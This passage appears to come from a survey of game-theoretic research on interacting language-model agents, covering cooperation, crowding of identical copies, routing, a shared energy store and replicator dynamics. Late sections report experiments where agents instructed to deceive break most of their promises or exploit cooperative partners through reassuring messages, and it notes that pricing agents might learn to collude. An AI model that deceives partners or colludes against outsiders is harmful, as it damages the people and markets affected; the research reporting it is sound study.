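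$$\theta=\frac{15-2x-y}{y}.$$

The first agent's weight rose from 0 to 0.4 in the second round and reached 1 by the fifth. Near the end of the game, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9 and 5.25 in round 10, corresponding to weights of 0.6 and 0. Under full backward induction, agents would have produced 5 from the first round on, so this agent anticipated the end of the game but did not reason all the way back to the first round.

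Cooperation broke down when the agents saw only the total of everyone's actions, even though an agent can calculate its profit from that total and its own action. It also broke down abruptly when the agents valued the good very differently. Two owners who deploy their agents separately on the same platform may well face both conditions.

### Learning towards an equilibrium of the repeated game

Kang proves that agents playing an infinitely repeated game eventually come close to an equilibrium of that game if they learn about one another in the following way. Each agent starts with probabilities for a finite list of strategies that the others might be following, and updates them by Bayes' rule as it observes play. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays a best response to it, taking future rounds into account. Kang argues that this describes a language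 model better than exact optimisation does, because a language model samples its output.

Drawing one strategy instead of weighing all of them makes an agent's choices worse, but not by much once it is fairly sure. If the strategies on the list have probabilities $p_1,p_2,\dots$, the expected loss is at most

$$1-\sum_k p_k^2,$$

on a scale where payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An agent that gives one strategy 90% and another 10% loses at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, the loss is at most 0.02.

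The other part of the proof goes back to 1993 work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. If an agent's initial beliefs don't rule out what happens, its predictions of future play eventually become accurate along the path that play takes. Agents that respond almost optimally to almost accurate predictions are close to an equilibrium, though they may remain wrong about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

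Suppose each of the two assistants believes there is an 80% chance that the other holds back until it sees flooding and then floods forever, and a 20% chance that it always floods. Each draws one of these strategies at random with those probabilities and responds to it, with $\delta$ above 0.4. With probability 64%, both hold back in the first round. Each then knows that the other doesn't always flood, and they cooperate from then on. With probability 36%, at least one floods in the first round, and both flood forever afterwards. Both outcomes are equilibria of the repeated game, so the theorem is consistent with the cooperation in the experiments but does not guarantee that agents will cooperate.

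Kang also proves that agents which predict only the others' next move, and respond to that, end up near an equilibrium of the one-round game, which for the assistants means flooding. Neither theorem applies to the ten-round games, because both require an interaction that never ends.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The true strategy of the other agents must be on an agent's list. Since those agents are learning too, the list has to include the behaviour of an agent that updates its own beliefs.
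- The course of play must eventually separate the true strategy from any other that would call for a different response.
- All agents must see all past actions.
- The game must not belong to a class, which includes rock-paper-scissors, in which learning and responding well can be incompatible.

The theorem also gives no limit on how long learning takes. An operator that retrains or replaces an agent changes the strategy that the others are trying to learn, and if this happens often, they may never learn the current one.

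Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, playing against itself in five games, with 20 runs of each. Every run lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. One version of the agent chose its actions directly, with the model's reasoning switched off. Another predicted the opponent's next move and then acted. In the full version, the model picked a likely opponent strategy from a menu, and a program simulated how candidate responses would do against it.

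In rounds 190 to 200, almost all versions played actions that fit some equilibrium. The full version kept to a specific cooperative pattern in at least 99.5% of those rounds, compared with 0% for the other two. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the figures were 73–79% for the full version and at most 15% for the others.

The comparison is uneven because the prompts described the cooperative pattern and encouraged the agents to expect it from their opponent, and only the full version had a program to work out the consequences. The results support Kang's procedure, but they provide little evidence about whether a language-model agent without such a program would converge in the same way.

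### Training against varied opponents

Developers can train an agent to work out who it is facing, instead of giving it beliefs about its opponents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against opponents with fixed random rules. Each rule set the opponent's chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The networks were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

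Networks that trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with one another. Those that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did those that received information about the opponent at the start of each game. Weis and colleagues explain the difference in three steps:

1. A network that faces many unknown opponents learns to adapt within a game, by observing the opponent and moving towards a best response.
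2. This makes it possible to exploit the network. A second network that trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to steer it into cooperating on unfair terms and took the larger share of the gains.
3. When two networks with this skill met and continued training, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

One of the two training methods repeatedly retrains its network on data from all earlier stages, much like the averaging over past deployments that stabilized the forecasting assistant in the previous section. With the other method, pairs of exploiters first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection.

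The networks in these experiments were small recurrent ones that had never seen text, although VentureBeat reported the result as one about language-model agents. Alexander Meulemans, a co-author, told the outlet that developers should train their agents in mixed pools instead of with a few agents in fixed roles. That seems worth trying, but the experiments cover only one game with two players. The same mechanism could also produce cooperation that harms outsiders. For example, pricing agents trained this way might learn to collude more easily.

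*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, 2025) presents an earlier theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as those of others. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, so two identical agents can cooperate even in a single round, with no threat of punishment. If their beliefs don't rule out the truth, these agents converge to a state in which each does the best it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. This state need not be a Nash equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium each agent treats the others' strategies as independent of its own.

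## Many copies of the same model in one environment

Similarity helps identical agents cooperate, but it hurts them when they do best by choosing differently, for example to avoid crowding the same road or server. Copies of one language model tend to make the same choice when given the same information, so each added copy can make the existing copies less useful to their owners.

### The crowded bar and the minority game

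The economist Brian Arthur described the basic problem in 1994, using a bar called El Farol in Santa Fe. Every Thursday, a fixed group of people decide at the same time whether to go. Going is better than staying home if fewer than 60% of them go, and worse if more do. If everyone follows the same rule without randomising, the rule always fails, because everyone goes when it predicts an empty bar and nobody goes when it predicts a full one.

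Challet and Zhang turned this into the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In each round, an odd number of players simultaneously choose one of two sides, using the record of past rounds, and those on the less crowded side win. With eleven players, at most five can win a round. An average of 4.1 win if they all toss fair coins, and none win if they all reason identically, because they all choose the same side.

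Partial likeness also does harm. Suppose $N$ agents each go to the bar with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is $\rho$. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of the number that go as

$$N p(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

If 100 agents each attend with probability $p=1/2$ and choose independently, attendance typically differs from 50 by about 5. The typical difference rises to about 25 if the correlation between any two agents' choices is 0.25.

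### What a better model is worth

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) examines how much a better model is worth in the minority game when other players have it too. A share $f$ of the agents run a strong "frontier" model and the rest run a weaker one. For a given record of past rounds, the weaker agents favour the same side, and each picks it with probability $\frac12+\varepsilon$. Each frontier agent picks the opposite side with probability $q$.

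Count an agent as $+1$ if it takes the side the weaker agents lean towards, and as $-1$ otherwise. The average is $2\varepsilon$ for the weaker agents and $-(2q-1)$ for the frontier agents, so the average over everyone is

$$D(f) = 2\varepsilon(1-f) - (2q-1)f.$$

As long as $D$ is positive, the side that frontier agents prefer is the less crowded one, and it wins. When $D$ is negative, the frontier agents have crowded that side themselves. The change comes at $D=0$, where

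$$f^* = \frac{2\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon+2q-1}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $q=0.8$, this is $0.2/(0.2+0.6)$, or 25%. A perfectly reliable model ($q=1$) would reach the threshold at only 17%, because more of its copies pick the same side.

Suppose winners gain a point and losers lose one. In a large population where fewer than 25% of the agents are copies of the frontier model, each copy gains 0.6 points per round on average and each weaker agent loses 0.2, so the copies have an advantage of 0.8 points. Chong and colleagues make two opposite predictions for what happens above 25%.

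If the copies herd, they all keep using the same rule. In a group of 50 frontier agents and 50 weaker agents, suppose 40 frontier agents and 20 weaker agents choose the side that weaker agents tend to avoid. That side loses because it has 60 of the 100 agents. Frontier agents lose 0.6 points on average and weaker agents gain 0.2, so the frontier agents' advantage becomes a disadvantage of 0.8 points. A model that chose that side more reliably would lose even more.

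If the copies split between the two sides, they can fill the winning side only while it remains the less crowded one. With 20 weaker agents already there, almost 30 frontier agents can join. About 30 of the 50 frontier agents then win and 20 lose, for an average gain of 0.2 points, while weaker agents still lose 0.2 on average. The frontier agents' advantage is now 0.4, or $2\varepsilon/f$ in general, which shrinks as copies spread but stays positive. No frontier agent on the losing side would gain by moving, because its move would make the other side the more crowded one. However, the game does not determine which copies lose in a given round.

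Owners can also respond by changing models. If copies herd, an owner gains by upgrading when the share of frontier agents is below $f^*$ and by downgrading when it is above. The share should therefore drift towards $f^*$, where neither model has an advantage.

### A pilot with eleven agents

Chong and colleagues tested these predictions with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the frontier model and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Each agent saw the last three winning sides, its own choices and payoffs in those rounds, and its total score, but not which models the other agents used. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis used the last 50.

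All agents in the pilot chose at the same time. The share of frontier agents changed only between runs, and no agent was added during a run, so the pilot compares different mixtures but does not show how a running system changes when a new agent joins.

| Frontier agents (of 11) | Share | Measured advantage | Predicted if copies herd | Predicted if copies share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
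| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The advantage vanished at a share of about 0.13. The formula gives 0.14 with $\varepsilon=0.039$ and $q=0.737$, which were estimated from runs with zero or one frontier agent. This agreement is weak evidence because the prediction's 95% range is 0.07 to 0.25. The measured threshold also depends on Chong and colleagues counting an advantage of 0.05 or less as none. It would be 0.17 if they required the advantage to reach zero.

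Each mixture had only one to three runs. The lone frontier agent lost points overall, though fewer than the others, and its advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13. The reversal with six frontier agents is clearer, since both runs showed it. But six out of eleven is a majority, so any group of that size that tended to make the same choice would have lost, whatever the reason. A shared rule that ignored the weaker agents would have given −0.28.

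When all eleven agents used the frontier model, they lost 0.40 points each per round. Eleven copies of the weaker model lost 0.26 points each, about the same as eleven agents deciding by fair coin flips would.

### Private coin tosses

Copies could avoid herding without communicating if each sometimes chose by coin toss instead of by its own reasoning. If a copy does this in a share $r$ of rounds, $2q-1$ shrinks to $(1-r)(2q-1)$. In the example with a threshold of 25%, tossing a coin half the time raises the threshold to 40% but cuts the advantage below the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5.

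A fixed rate therefore only postpones the reversal. To stay on the winning side at any share beyond $f^*$, the copies have to toss coins more often than

$$r^*(f) = 1-\frac{2\varepsilon(1-f)}{(2q-1)f}.$$

This is 67% of rounds when half of the agents are copies, and 96% when nine in ten are copies. In the second case, each copy gains only about 0.02 points per round and hardly uses its better model.

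In a second set of runs, Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number each round, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between frontier agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two frontier agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but hardly changed with three. None of these groups regained a clear advantage, and the lone frontier agent lost the advantage it had had. With six frontier agents, the disadvantage shrank from 0.33 to 0.24, but this comes from a single run. The agents seem to have made little use of the numbers. Only 58% of frontier choices matched the simple rule of picking side A when the number was below one half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

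Mori and Johnson compared language models with coin tosses more directly, in groups of three or four agents playing a version of the El Farol problem. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that each went with probability 1/2, so that average attendance equals capacity, would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

This benchmark is harsh, because the agents were told to maximise their own payoff. They scored by going when there was room and staying away when there wasn't. If four agents randomise independently and none can score more by changing its odds of going, each goes about 65% of the time, and they overload the bar in 57% of rounds. By that standard, only the larger models did badly.

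Model size may not be the reason either, because the 43 runs also varied in group size, capacity, method of randomising and the personality described in each prompt. Personality had a large effect. In groups of three with room for one, agents described as optimistic overloaded the bar in 89% of rounds, compared with 25% for agents described as cautious.

### Copies that try to differ

The agents in these two experiments did not know that they were playing against similar models. Knowing this seems to help less than one might expect. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and about 300 people to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city. Some had to match an unseen partner's answer, some had to avoid it, and some could answer as they liked. The partners gave the same answer this often:

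| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two models, averaged over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer freely | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models usually wrote in their reasoning, correctly, that they should pick something obscure, but copies often picked the same obscure answer. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. Having the models list up to 100 valid answers and then draw one at random worked better, with copies agreeing 12% of the time. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, also helped copies differ but made them worse at matching when that was the goal.

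Two copies of a model with the same instructions cannot choose different options more reliably than two agents that choose uniformly at random. If each copy independently chooses option $a$ with probability $x_a$, they choose the same option with probability $\sum_a x_a^2$. With $n$ options, this is at least $1/n$, the value in the uniform case.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing single-round games against copies of themselves. In two-player games that reward players for choosing differently, several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly all of the two-player games. Sinishaw and colleagues say the copies had no player number to break the tie, but also describe them as acting as Player 1 and Player 2. Given the limit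 above, the two stronger models probably used some cue that distinguished the copies.

The drop in agreement from 27% to 8% suggests that using different models helps, but different models may become more alike as they improve. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. More capable models were more strongly correlated with one another in this part, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Averaging over any number of such models could cut the variance only to about half that of a single model. Buying agents from several companies may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

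### Arriving one at a time

Simultaneous choice makes these problems worse, because copies that choose at the same moment often have the same information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose each day between two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so every trip takes 60 minutes when the agents split evenly.

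When the copies heard which road had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would see this tip and might crowd that road. Typically, 47 or 48 copies then took the other road, and trips averaged 95 minutes. With a split of 47 to 3, a copy that switched alone would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26, but few did, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. In groups of 15 copies and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the copies avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the copies.

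Now suppose the 50 copies arrive one at a time, see how many agents are already on each road, and stay on the road they choose. The first takes one road, the second sees it occupied and takes the other, and so on until there are 25 on each. The copies all follow the same rule, but each responds to a different state. If eleven copies entered a minority game this way, there would always be five winners, the most possible.

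*DPBench* (2026) supports this with a classic problem from computing. Five agents sit round a table, and each needs two forks that it shares with its neighbours. If each picks up one fork and waits for the other, nobody can eat. Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of games with simultaneous moves and in none when one agent acted at a time. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick also never got stuck when agents took turns, but at least one other model did.

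Taking turns helps only if newcomers see a fairly recent state. Suppose the traffic figures update after every ten arrivals. The ten copies in each group then all take the same road as each other, and the 50 end up split 30 to 20. The average trip takes 61.6 minutes, so a short delay does little harm. If all 50 arrive between two updates, they all take the same road and each trip takes 100 minutes.

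The incumbents also must not all adjust at once. When the copies in the road experiment knew only their own past trips, nearly all changed roads every day, like the three agents that kept switching servers in unison. Copies that arrived one at a time could fall into the same pattern if their operators later let them all choose again every night.

A newly added agent may also respond to a forecast of traffic instead of the actual traffic. Copies that received the warning mostly avoided the faster road, even when the message included both roads' travel times from the day before. A copy arriving alone with the same warning might also avoid an empty road, though Ezaki and colleagues did not test this.

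Giving copies different information can help when they must choose at the same time. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when every copy received only the previous day's travel times, and 65 minutes when five copies received the tip and warning instead.

### A shared mistake

Newcomers can do worse by using the same model, even when they arrive one at a time and see exactly what is left. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies firms that take turns, in random order, hiring the best remaining applicant according to a ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

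Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. Each firm has its own evaluator, who ranks the good applicant first with probability 60%, second with 20% and last with 20%, and the two evaluators' mistakes are independent. The firms can instead use an algorithm, for which the probabilities are 65%, 20% and 15%, but it gives both firms the same ranking. Their chances of hiring the good applicant are then:

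| Who uses the algorithm | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Firm 1 only | 47.5% | 42.25% | 89.75% |
| Both | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Firm 1 gains by adopting the algorithm. Firm 2 then gains a quarter of a percentage point by adopting it too, but Firm 1 loses five points. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it. When both use it, the second firm to hire can't correct the first one's mistake, because it has only the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions on the rankings, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators but leaves both firms worse off in this way.

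Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that the total value of the people hired in any equilibrium is at least half the best possible total, for any number of firms and rankings. Their proof requires, roughly, that each ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. If a ranking can be wrong more often than right, the guarantee weakens as the bias grows, and in the extreme there is no limit on the loss.

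## Language-model agents tested against the equilibrium predictions

Researchers can test much of this theory by having language-model agents play a game with a known stable state. Most such experiments keep the population fixed and test only whether the agents reach that state. A few track which kinds of agent spread through a population, which is closer to studying what happens when new agents join.

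### Guessing how many others will join

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, used a game in which company makes an option more attractive. An agent that stays out gets nothing, and agent $i$ gains

$$\theta_i+\beta N-p$$

from joining. Here $\theta_i$ is what joining is worth to the agent by itself, $N$ is the number of others who join, $\beta$ is the strength of the network effect and $p$ is the price.

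In their small example, six people with values of 1 to 6 decide whether to attend a conference, with $\beta=0.5$ and a price of 4.4. In the only stable state, the people with values of 3 to 6 attend. Person 3 gains 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1 by attending, and person 2 would lose 0.4.

If these people decided one at a time and could see who had signed up, the order would matter. They would reach the stable state in one pass if they decided in order from highest value to lowest. In the reverse order, the first four would stay away and persons 5 and 6 would attend. If the others could then reconsider, person 4 would join, followed by person 3.

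The agents in the experiment had no such list to look at. Fifty GPT-5 agents, with values of 0 to 49, decided simultaneously, and each forecast how many would join. Liu and colleagues measured the typical (root-mean-square) error of these forecasts, taking the stable number as correct:

| Prices | Weak effects ($\beta=0.25$), short → long history | Strong effects ($\beta=0.75$), short → long history |
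|---|---|---|
| One round, no history | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Falling steadily | 9.0 → 2.5 | 17.2 → 5.0 |
| Rising steadily | 6.2 → 2.2 | 11.1 → 5.2 |
| Swinging, ever less | 15.9 → 6.5 | 18.7 → 13.9 |
| Swinging, ever more | 17.2 → 4.3 | 18.7 → 9.1 |

Without history, the forecasts were too low at low prices and too high at high prices. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since any error must be an underestimate when the right answer is all 50 agents and an overestimate when it is none. The larger errors with strong effects don't necessarily mean worse reasoning, because the right answer is harder to predict accurately when it changes more with price. Raising the price by 1 removes about 4 participants from the stable state with strong effects, compared with about 1.3 with weak ones.

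A history of only the previous round was worse than none in three of the four price sequences. In the sequence where the price swings shrank, the stable number went from 0 to 50, then to 10, 40, 20 and 30, so the previous round was a very poor guide. Longer histories helped in every sequence, but their length is unclear. The paper gives the three history lengths as 1, 3 and 6 rounds in one place and as 1, 7 and 13 in another, although each run had only six rounds.

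The assumption that an agent knows what the others are doing when it responds failed here. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have settled under constant conditions, because the price changed in every round. At a constant price, even a crude rule, always expecting the last round's number of participants again, would have settled. With strong effects, if everyone expects ten participants fewer than the equilibrium number, the actual number is 7.5 below it, so agents following this rule would cut an error of ten to 2.4 within five rounds.

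### Two roads and too much switching

In *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) had 16 agents choose between two identical roads every day for 100 days. A trip takes 6 minutes plus 2 minutes for each agent on the road. In the stable state, each road has eight agents and every trip takes 22 minutes.

With GPT-4o, travel time on the first road averaged 22.3 minutes over the whole run, which is consistent with equilibrium, but the standard deviation from day to day was 13.2 minutes, compared with 3.55 for people in a similar laboratory experiment. Since each agent adds 2 minutes, the number of agents on a road typically differed from eight by 6.6, so on most days nearly all of them took the same road. If each agent had chosen by tossing a coin, the typical difference would have been 2.

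On days when the agents split unevenly, most of them are on the slower road. By these figures, the average trip took about 33 minutes with GPT-4o and 23 with people. One agent quoted in the paper had spent 38 minutes on a road that all 16 agents had chosen, while the other road would have taken 6. It switched roads the next day, and presumably many others did too.

The prompts gave the agents different personalities and incomes, but this made little difference to GPT-4o's choices. Four other models fluctuated less, with standard deviations of 4.7 to 6.2 minutes. But with one of them, Yi-medium, an average of about ten of the 16 agents took the first road, although it was more than nine minutes slower.

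The GPT-4o agents violated the assumption that agents move one at a time and independently, and the Yi-medium agents violated the assumption that each agent plays a best response. The problem with GPT-4o also appeared in the newer GPT-5.4 mini, whose copies crowded onto one road in the previous section.

Agents that change their minds less readily do settle. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose between two roads for 20 days, with instructions that made them somewhat reluctant to switch roads. On the first day, they all took the road that was faster when empty. They then spread out until both roads took equally long, and kept that split.

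Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, put the inertia into a formula instead. One copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 stood for each group of travellers and kept a list of the shares that used each route. When the model revised the shares itself, traffic on three test networks mostly kept swinging for all 50 days. In the alternative version, the model named only the routes it wanted to use more, and a fixed rule multiplied the share of every other route by $1-\eta_t$, where

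$$\eta_t=\frac{1}{3+t}$$

on day $t$. Traffic then came close to equilibrium within about ten days. Most of the credit probably belongs to the shrinking steps, because a program that always named the fastest route and used the same steps did about as well.

Like the shrinking learning rates discussed earlier, these steps make agents slow to respond to newcomers. Suppose a newcomer makes it best to cut a route's share from 50% to 30%. Two steps are enough to make this change starting on day 0, but it takes about 35 days starting on day 50.

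### The same game described in different ways

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 GPT-4o agents played a routing game for 40 rounds. Each of the two routes has one half with a fixed cost of 210 and another where each agent's cost is 10 times the number of agents on it. With nine agents on each route, every agent's total cost is 300.

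A free link then lets agents combine the two halves that have no fixed cost. If all 18 do so, each pays 180 twice, or 360. No agent gains by switching back alone, since that would cost 180 + 210 = 390. The extra link therefore makes everyone worse off in the stable state, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

In an earlier laboratory experiment, 14.8 of 18 people used the link on average. The figure for the agents depended on what their prompts contained:

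- 4.7 agents used it when they saw a full transcript with everyone's choices and their own payoffs.
- 17.7 agents used it when they saw a short summary of their own choices and regrets, meaning how much more the best route would have paid in each round.

The second prompt makes the task much easier, because finding a best response mostly consists of calculating the regret. Prompts with summaries also made agents switch routes less often.

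The basic model assumes that an agent's choice depends on the state and not on how it is described. That assumption failed here, but agents that missed the equilibrium were not worse off. With the free link, agents that saw full transcripts generally earned more than those that saw summaries, because the equilibrium is a bad outcome. Scoring agents by their distance from equilibrium would therefore rank them in the wrong order for their owners.

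### Draining a shared energy store

In a congestion game, a resource is as good as new once its users leave. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested agents on a resource that remembers. Four copies of one model each manage a household that needs 10 kWh at night and has 7.25 kWh to spare by day. Together they are 11 kWh short every night, and they can draw this from a shared store. The store holds $K=60$ kWh when full and starts half full. When it contains $S$, it regrows each day by

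$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right).$$

Regrowth peaks at $rK/4$, when the store is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied $r$ so that this peak was above, equal to or below the 11 kWh that the households lacked.

Suppose the peak is 9.17 kWh and the agents draw 11 kWh every night. The store loses only 1.83 kWh in the first round, but it regrows more slowly as it empties, and it runs out in the tenth round. To prevent this, each household would have to use about 0.46 kWh less per night from the start, which is under 5% of what it needs.

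Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted, and a warning that heavy use could reduce the store's future capacity for everyone. It included no instruction to protect the store, and the agents could not communicate. Each model played ten runs of 24 rounds per condition, without knowing when a run would end. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level. The last two columns are for calculated "open-access" agents, which maximise their own service over time, discounting each later round by a factor $\gamma$.

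| Peak regrowth | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 | Open access, $\gamma=0.90$ | Open access, $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% | 58% | 0% |

At the lowest regrowth rate, the store was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The agents drained it further than patient selfish agents ($\gamma=0.95$) would have, but no further than impatient ones ($\gamma=0.90$). Service twenty rounds from now counts for 36% of service today at the higher discount factor and 12% at the lower. Nobody gave the language models a discount factor, so their behaviour can look like a mistake or like selfish impatience, depending on which value is used as the benchmark. A planner acting for all four households would have kept the store above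 half full even with $\gamma=0.90$.

More reasoning helped only Gemini. At the lowest regrowth rate, it cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10%, but GPT and Grok did no better.

The basic model's assumption of myopia describes these agents fairly well. Its account of the resource is wrong, because the resource's condition here depends on past use as well as present use. A newcomer to such a system could find the resource ruined by agents that had already left.

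### Adoption as a form of entry

A new kind of agent can also enter a population because people copy whatever works. The standard model of this is replicator dynamics. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses type $i$, $\pi_i$ is what that type earns on average, and $\bar\pi$ is the average over everyone, then

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,(\pi_i-\bar\pi),$$

where $\dot x_i$ is the speed at which the share changes. Types that earn more than average spread, and the others shrink.

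Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, used this model to study how well a population resists hostile newcomers. Their agents all ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model. Neutral agents were privately told to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents to avoid exploiting others, and deceptive agents to mislead others for gain. Pairs played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which 10% of all moves were reversed at random, so an agent could not be sure whether its partner had meant to defect.

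Their measured payoffs can serve for one step of the calculation. A neutral agent earned 2.33 per round against another neutral agent and 1.55 against a deceptive one. A deceptive agent earned 1.69 against a neutral one and 1.45 against its own kind. Suppose 10% of a population is deceptive and the rest neutral:

- Neutral agents earn 0.9 × 2.33 + 0.1 × 1.55 = 2.25.
- Deceptive agents earn 0.9 × 1.69 + 0.1 × 1.45 = 1.67.
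- The average is 2.19, so the deceptive share changes at a rate of 0.1 × (1.67 − 2.19), or about −0.05.

After a tenth of a time unit, the deceptive share is down from 10% to about 9.5%, and it keeps falling.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues repeated the full calculation for 2,000 random resamples of their games. When agents could not communicate, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the resamples and an all-deceptive one in 26%. When agents could send messages, benevolent agents tended to take over and deceptive ones died out. Honest agents could use messages to explain an accidental defection. After both sides had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them.

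Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game where each agent either harvested apples or did cleaning, which earned nothing but kept the apples growing for everyone. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each of the others dropped from 2.14 to 1.38. The benevolent agents could not stop cleaning for the deceiver without also stopping for one another, so its reassuring messages increased its earnings. A neutral newcomer to the same group earned less with messages, 1.50 instead of 4.03.

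The "invader" in these groups appears to play from the first round, as the other agents do. The test therefore shows how a hostile minority fares, but not whether a group with habits that already work would resist a hostile agent that joined later. It also covers only one small model.

Code is harder to fake than messages. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had copies of the Kimi K2 model play by submitting programs. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Copies instructed to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents. A platform that hosts many agents could perhaps require this kind of openness from newcomers, though owners may not want to reveal how their agents decide.

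### Hundreds of users copying one another

Willis and colleagues simulated adoption on a larger scale, with 512 users who each had an assistant. Each assistant was defined by its model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or GPT-5.4 mini) and its attitude (Selfish or Collective). For each combination, the model wrote 512 strategies in advance, first in words and then as code, so the simulation could run for 2,000 generations without calling a language model again.

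In every generation, the assistants play 20-round games in random groups. Each user then looks at one other user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)}},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the user's own result and $\pi_j$ the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a weak preference for success. A user copies someone who did better by 0.1 with a probability of 52.5%, and someone who did worse by 0.1 with 47.5%. When the differences are small, the average effect is that of replicator dynamics at half speed. A few users also change model or attitude at random.

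The assistants played three games. In the public goods game, the group doubles every contribution and divides it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half contribute. The third game is about harvesting a stock that regrows. Welfare of 0% is the worst total possible and 100% the best:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
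|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group size matters partly because an assistant that contributes 1 in the public goods game gets back 2 divided by the size of the group. It loses 0.50 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.

The other reason is that a small group can be all Collective by chance. If half of all users are Collective, one in eight Collective users lands in a group of four with three other Collective users. Such groups do very well, and other users copy their members. In groups of 64 this almost never happens, so Selfish users nearly always have someone to exploit.

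Outcomes depended on the model as well as the attitude, because the models interpreted the attitudes differently. Gemini's Collective strategies were the least cooperative in all three games. In the shared-stock game, groups of 64 that used only these strategies reached about 50% of the possible welfare. But in the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated enough to keep welfare fairly high even in all-Selfish groups.

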